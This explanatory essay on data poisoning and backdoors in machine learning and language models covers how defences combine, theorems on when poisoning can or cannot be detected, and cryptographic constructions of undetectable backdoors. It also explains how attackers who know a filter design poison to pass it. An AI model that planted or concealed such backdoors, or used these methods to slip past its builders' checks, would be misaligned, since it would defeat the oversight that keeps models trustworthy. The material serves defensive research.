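Such rules work only if the harmful action looks different from the permitted ones. An agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong file to the wrong person. The rules also don't help if the poison changes only what the model writes, for example by making it favour one brand. Strict rules also interrupt legitimate work. If a check wrongly stops 1% of an office's 10,000 daily tool calls, someone has to review 100 harmless actions a day and may soon approve them without looking.

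### Which defences cover each other's gaps

Two defences work well together only if they miss different attacks. Suppose a data filter misses 20% of attacks and a model scanner misses 12%. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%

but if the scanner misses only attacks that the filter misses too, it is 12%. Researchers usually test defences on separate sets of attacks, so a developer can't simply multiply their published rates. False alarms also add up. Two data filters that wrongly flag 3.6% and 7.8% of the clean examples could together remove up to 11.4% of them.

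| Combination | How the defences help each other | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency test and LLM judge | One finds unusual words, the other suspicious meaning | A trusted reference dataset and a judge's review of the examples | Poison with normal words and harmless-looking content |
| SPECTRE and model repair | Repair can weaken a backdoor if SPECTRE misses some poison | An extra training run and trusted data | Backdoors that survive the repair |
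| Filter for single items and voting | The filter can bring the poison count below the voting limit | Lower accuracy, and 100 models for every answer | More poison than the limit after filtering |
| Trigger scanner and activation probe | The probe may react to a trigger that the scanner didn't find | Access to the weights and monitoring of every query | Triggers unlike those used to test either defence |
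| Direct questions and limits on tools | Questions can expose a constant bias, and limits can stop a triggered action | Auditors' time and interrupted work | A triggered change in what the model writes |

If a developer filters the data before training the models that vote, the voting guarantee holds only if the filter judges each image separately by a fixed rule. Suppose 100 of a builder's images are poisoned and such a filter catches 80. The remaining 20 are below the limit of 24 for a vote of 70 to 20, so they can't change the result. With a spectral filter, one poisoned image can affect which clean images the developer removes from many of the parts, so it could influence more than one model.

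The best combination of defenses depends mainly on which steps the developer can practically repeat. Training a traffic-sign classifier twice takes little compute, so the developer can run SPECTRE, retrain, and repair the retrained model with trusted photographs. If an error could cause an accident and there is enough data, voting may be worthwhile too.

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded language model can check its own examples with word counts and an LLM judge, and scan the model before and after fine-tuning. If the scanner finds a trigger only after fine-tuning, the company's own data is the more likely source. The company can't inspect the original training data, so it should give an agent built on the model only the permissions it needs, even if no scan finds a trigger.

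## Whether stealthy poisoning can always be detected

Experiments can't settle whether detection is always possible, because they cover only the attacks and defences that somebody has tried. Draganov and colleagues' poison survived eleven data-level defences, but another defence might have caught it. A filter that stops every published attack might also fail against the next one. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs instead. Some of their theorems are about finding poison in a dataset or recognising a backdoored model, and others are about noticing a trigger when someone uses it. A proof about one of these tasks often implies nothing about the others.

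### Signals spread across harmless items

One reason to doubt that poisoning can always be detected is that every poisoned item can be harmless by itself. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 reviews of 1,000 equally popular films. An attacker who wants a chatbot to mention one film more often picks the film at random and adds 50 reviews of it, each written like a genuine one. To someone who doesn't know which film the attacker picked, each added review, read alone, looks like a normal review of a random film. Any check that examines reviews one at a time will therefore flag the same share of poisoned reviews as genuine ones.

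Counting each film's reviews across the whole dataset easily catches this attack. Each film should have about 10 reviews, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the attacker's film has about 60. The argument therefore applies to item-by-item review, but not to tests that look at all the items together. Those tests can also fail if the attack needs few poisoned items. With 5 extra reviews, the film would have about 15, and around 80 of the 1,000 films would have at least that many by chance.

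If the defender knows the trigger, effective poison can't escape every whole-dataset test. Suppose the trigger works in 95% of models trained on poisoned datasets and, by accident, in 5% of models trained on clean ones. The defender can train a model on the suspect dataset and try the trigger, which is a test with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In general,

largest gap a whole-dataset test can reach ≥ share of poisoned models in which the trigger works − share of clean models in which it works

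A defender who doesn't know the trigger does not have this guarantee. If there are 1,000 possible triggers and each works by accident in 5% of clean models, a typical clean model responds to about 50 of them, so one more planted by an attacker would not stand out.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, make the more general claim that a statistical test can always detect effective poisoning, even if the attacker is unknown and has unlimited computing power. Their proof assumes that the data source was clean at some point and that clean data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the items would not change the probability of the dataset. Web text doesn't fit the second assumption well, because its topics change with the news even without an attack.

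The guarantee is also weaker than the title suggests. It requires only that the test do better than guessing, so a test that is right 51% of the time would meet it. In experiments the test did much better, with error rates close to those of the best existing method on two image datasets. But those results depend on the attacks tried, as in any experiment.

### A trigger as an ordinary feature

A model learns to use any feature that predicts the label, including a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to label any picture with an added hat as a cat. The paper also describes triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and adding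 antlers has a similar effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

Now imagine two worlds with identical datasets. In one, cat owners like to photograph their cats in hats. In the other, an attacker made the hat pictures. A detector that sees only the dataset has to give the same answer in both worlds, so if it catches the attacker it also accuses the cat owners. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some assumption about the data or the attack, and they list the ones that existing defences rely on:

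| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean items have clearly different internal features | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | An attack designed to keep the features similar |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | A large but natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned items don't help the model classify clean ones | Filters that look for groups of incompatible items | Some clean-label poison |
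| Features found in many items are enough for good accuracy | Votes over separately trained models | Important features that only a few items have |

The two-worlds argument is sound, but builders often have more than the dataset. Provenance records could show that two new accounts posted 400 of the 500 hat pictures. A comparison with trusted data could show that hats appear in 0.1% of reliable cat photographs and 5% of the suspect ones. Lukas and Kerschbaum assume that builders have a small trusted set, on the grounds that some sources restrict who can post. Neither kind of evidence proves an attack, since the two accounts might belong to a shop that sells hats for cats. But provenance records let a builder investigate the accounts, which the images alone do not.

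Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model:

strength at k = average output after training with k + 1 examples of the feature − average output after training with k examples

The average is over pictures that have the feature. If the score for "cat" on pictures with hats rises from 0.40 to 0.45 when the number of hat pictures in training goes from 20 to 21, the strength of the hat feature at 20 is 0.05. Grass might have a strength close to zero, because so many training pictures already contain it. To measure the strength of a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that takes less computation, and removes the examples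 that contain the strongest feature.

They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is reasonable for a builder who wants to remove exploitable triggers of any origin, but it doesn't help a customer who needs to know whether a supplier cheated. Removing strong features could also damage the model, because pictures of a rare dog breed are a strong feature too, and deleting them would leave the model unable to recognise the breed.

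### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The theorems least favorable to detection come from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its details.

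Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats some digits of the application as a signature for the rest and approves the loan if the signature is valid. If 1 in 2^128 strings is valid, someone who guessed a billion strings a second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of finding one. The bank can therefore test the classifier as much as it likes without setting off the backdoor, although someone who examined the classifier's weights might notice the signature check.

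The second construction hides the backdoor from people who have the weights as well. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer has random weights gᵢ and bᵢ. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The company draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, chosen so that adding a secret key to the input x moves each wave by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. This holds even if the bank also has the training data, which the company hasn't touched. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get the key.

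A detector with unlimited computing power could still find this backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that exception for another class of networks. If the first layer compresses n input numbers to m, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about

√(m/n)

if constants and logarithmic factors are ignored. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels compressed to 100 numbers, this is about 0.026. No test of the weights could then have a true-positive rate more than about 2.6 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

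This result requires the first layer to be random and stay untrained, the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range. Unusually, the backdoor lets the company change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could hide something the model should notice. The proof that nobody else can find such changes still relies on cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the cosine construction is flawed because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the company's.

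### Why adding data doesn't give the same protection

In all these constructions, the dishonest company alters the model or the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts text or pictures on the web controls neither. The company can write a signature check directly into the weights, but an outsider has to get ordinary training to learn one from examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral filters can find traces of it. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't prove that poisoning can always be detected, since those filters miss some attacks. Nobody seems to have proved that poisoning can be undetectable either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reviews earlier poisoning attacks and finds none with a formal guarantee against all efficient detectors.

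*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what data poisoning can hide. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If an attacker can teach a model this rule through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it this way.

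Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A defender can find that position by checking all 16 against the examples. Each wrong position fits an example by luck half the time, so after 10 examples the chance that at least one wrong position still fits them all is about 1.5%. Under the hard rule, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the list is a trigger if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

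| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists | Attacker's accuracy on its training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% | 90% to 94% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% | 82% to 87% |

The ranges cover four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trained with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%, so under the hard rule the attacker's models had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

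The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not noticing that one exists. The defender must already have labelled triggers, which a builder who suspects nothing doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko got the labels from the backdoored model itself using a trigger-search tool. This worked fairly well for triggers made of up to eight required strings and usually failed for ten. The tool was also given the response the attacker wanted, so this defender still had a large advantage.

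The theorem also does not cover poison whose content the attacker computes from the trigger, such as Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger images and Wallace and colleagues' edited film reviews. So for some of the stealthiest attacks, no one has proved either that they can be undetectable or that the defender can reconstruct the trigger.

### Attackers who know the filter

A filter lets through every item that meets certain conditions. An attacker who knows the conditions can search for the most harmful data that meet them. If any harmful data meet the conditions, the filter will let them through, however well it worked against attackers who didn't know about it.

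Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that such data often exist. They tested five common filters, each set to remove the most unusual 5% of every class. Attacks designed with the filters in mind added 3% poison and raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The older attacks they tested, which ignored the filters, all failed. Coordinated poison even got past filters that compared each item with the rest of the data, so using the whole dataset doesn't by itself make a test reliable.

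These experiments favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were also simple linear classifiers. Because the attacks were indiscriminate, a builder would notice a spam filter with a 24% error rate on a clean validation set, whereas a backdoor would pass that check.

Certified defences reply to this argument by limiting the damage from every attack that the filter lets through, including attacks nobody has thought of. For a simple model, the reasoning is short. Training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total can't be higher than that of any other model of the same kind. For any such reference model,

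trained model's clean loss ≤ reference model's clean loss + ε × reference model's worst loss on an item that passes the filter

where ε is the number of poisoned items per clean item. If the reference model has a clean loss of 0.10 and a worst loss of 2, then 3% poison can raise the trained model's clean loss to at most 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. The limit holds only if training really finds the minimum and the poison can't shift the filter's conditions. Koh and colleagues mention earlier certificates for two image datasets, and concentrated some of their attacks on the spam and review data because those were easier to damage.

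A limit on average clean loss does little to rule out backdoors, which barely affect clean data. A vote over separately trained models does limit backdoors, but only up to a fixed number of poisoned items. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, even for a small number of poisoned items. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned item can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. The attacker has to know general facts such as the size of the dataset and the range of its values, but not the individual items. The proof doesn't show that the poisoned item would get past a filter, and the paper leaves provably undetectable triggers to future work.

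Builders could also keep their tests secret or change them. Suppose a builder has ten filters and uses three at random, and an attack gets past six of the ten. The chance that it gets past all three is

(6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) = 1/6

Choosing a filter at random helps only if the filters fail on different attacks. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to get past a broad range of filters at once, so choosing randomly among them would have helped little. There seems to be no general theorem that secret tests defeat an attacker who expects them.

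Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence in which the operator adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This neutralises backdoors that make only small changes to an input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes, so the defence depends partly on keeping that amount secret. In web-scale poisoning, the model's builder also has the advantage of acting last, because it can apply a new filter to pages that the attacker posted years ago.

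### Comparing a model with copies of itself

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a positive result about detecting a trigger when it is used, in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a kind of input and an honest model, and one input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker changes the model's answer on that input and on at most a fraction ε of all others. The defender sees either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

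The defender trains copies of the model on small samples that the model has labelled. Suppose the model labels a suspicious picture "speed limit", and a backdoor could affect at most 1 in 10,000 pictures. The defender has the model label 1,000 random pictures and trains a copy on them. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing no affected pictures, in which case the copy learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this many times and flags the suspicious picture if most copies label it "stop".

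This works only if 1,000 pictures are enough to learn the task. A standard measure of how much data a type of model needs is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender wins with a probability of about

1 − c × VC dimension × ε

where c is a constant, or half the time if that is larger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at 1 in a million, the defender loses only about c games in 1,000. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

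The general method can also take far too long to run. It becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the type of model from examples. For decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, an even faster defence works if the tree isn't too large and inputs are uniformly random. A random input has at most about a 1 in a million chance of reaching any given end point that is 20 or more questions deep. If the tree has 1,000 end points, at most about 1 in 1,000 inputs takes such a long path, so an input that does is suspicious.

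If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the change is hidden from anyone who reads it. Kaneko points out that defenders don't face this obstacle when the attacker only supplies labels, because that attacker doesn't write the model's internal program.

The attacker in the game can rewrite the whole model, which an outsider poisoning real data can't do. But the game's attacker has to accept a random trigger, while a real one can choose a trigger that suits the attack. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose both the honest and the altered model after seeing the trigger, adding a backdoor could look exactly like removing one, and the defender could do no better than guess.

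### When detection is possible, impossible or unknown

| Situation | Can the defender detect the attack? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The defender knows the trigger and can train a model on the suspect data | Yes | The trigger must work much more often in poisoned models than in clean ones |
| The reviewer sees one item at a time, and each poisoned item has the same distribution as a clean one | No | The reviewer has no provenance and can't compare items |
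| The detector sees only a dataset that could also have arisen naturally | No | The builder has no trusted data or other outside evidence |
| A dishonest trainer controls the random numbers in training | Not by any efficient test of the weights | The network must be of a type that the proofs cover, and cryptographic assumptions must hold for some of them |
| Someone uses a randomly chosen trigger on a model of an easily learned type | Yes, at that moment | The backdoor must affect few enough inputs |
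| An outsider adds natural-looking, correctly labelled items with an unknown trigger to web-scale data | Unknown | No theorem covers this case without strong extra assumptions |

Showing that detection is impossible in the last case would require constructing poison that works through ordinary training and proving that no efficient test can separate the poisoned dataset from clean data, even with the provenance and trusted examples that builders have in practice. Showing that detection is always possible would require a test that finds unknown triggers without also flagging the many natural features that behave like them.
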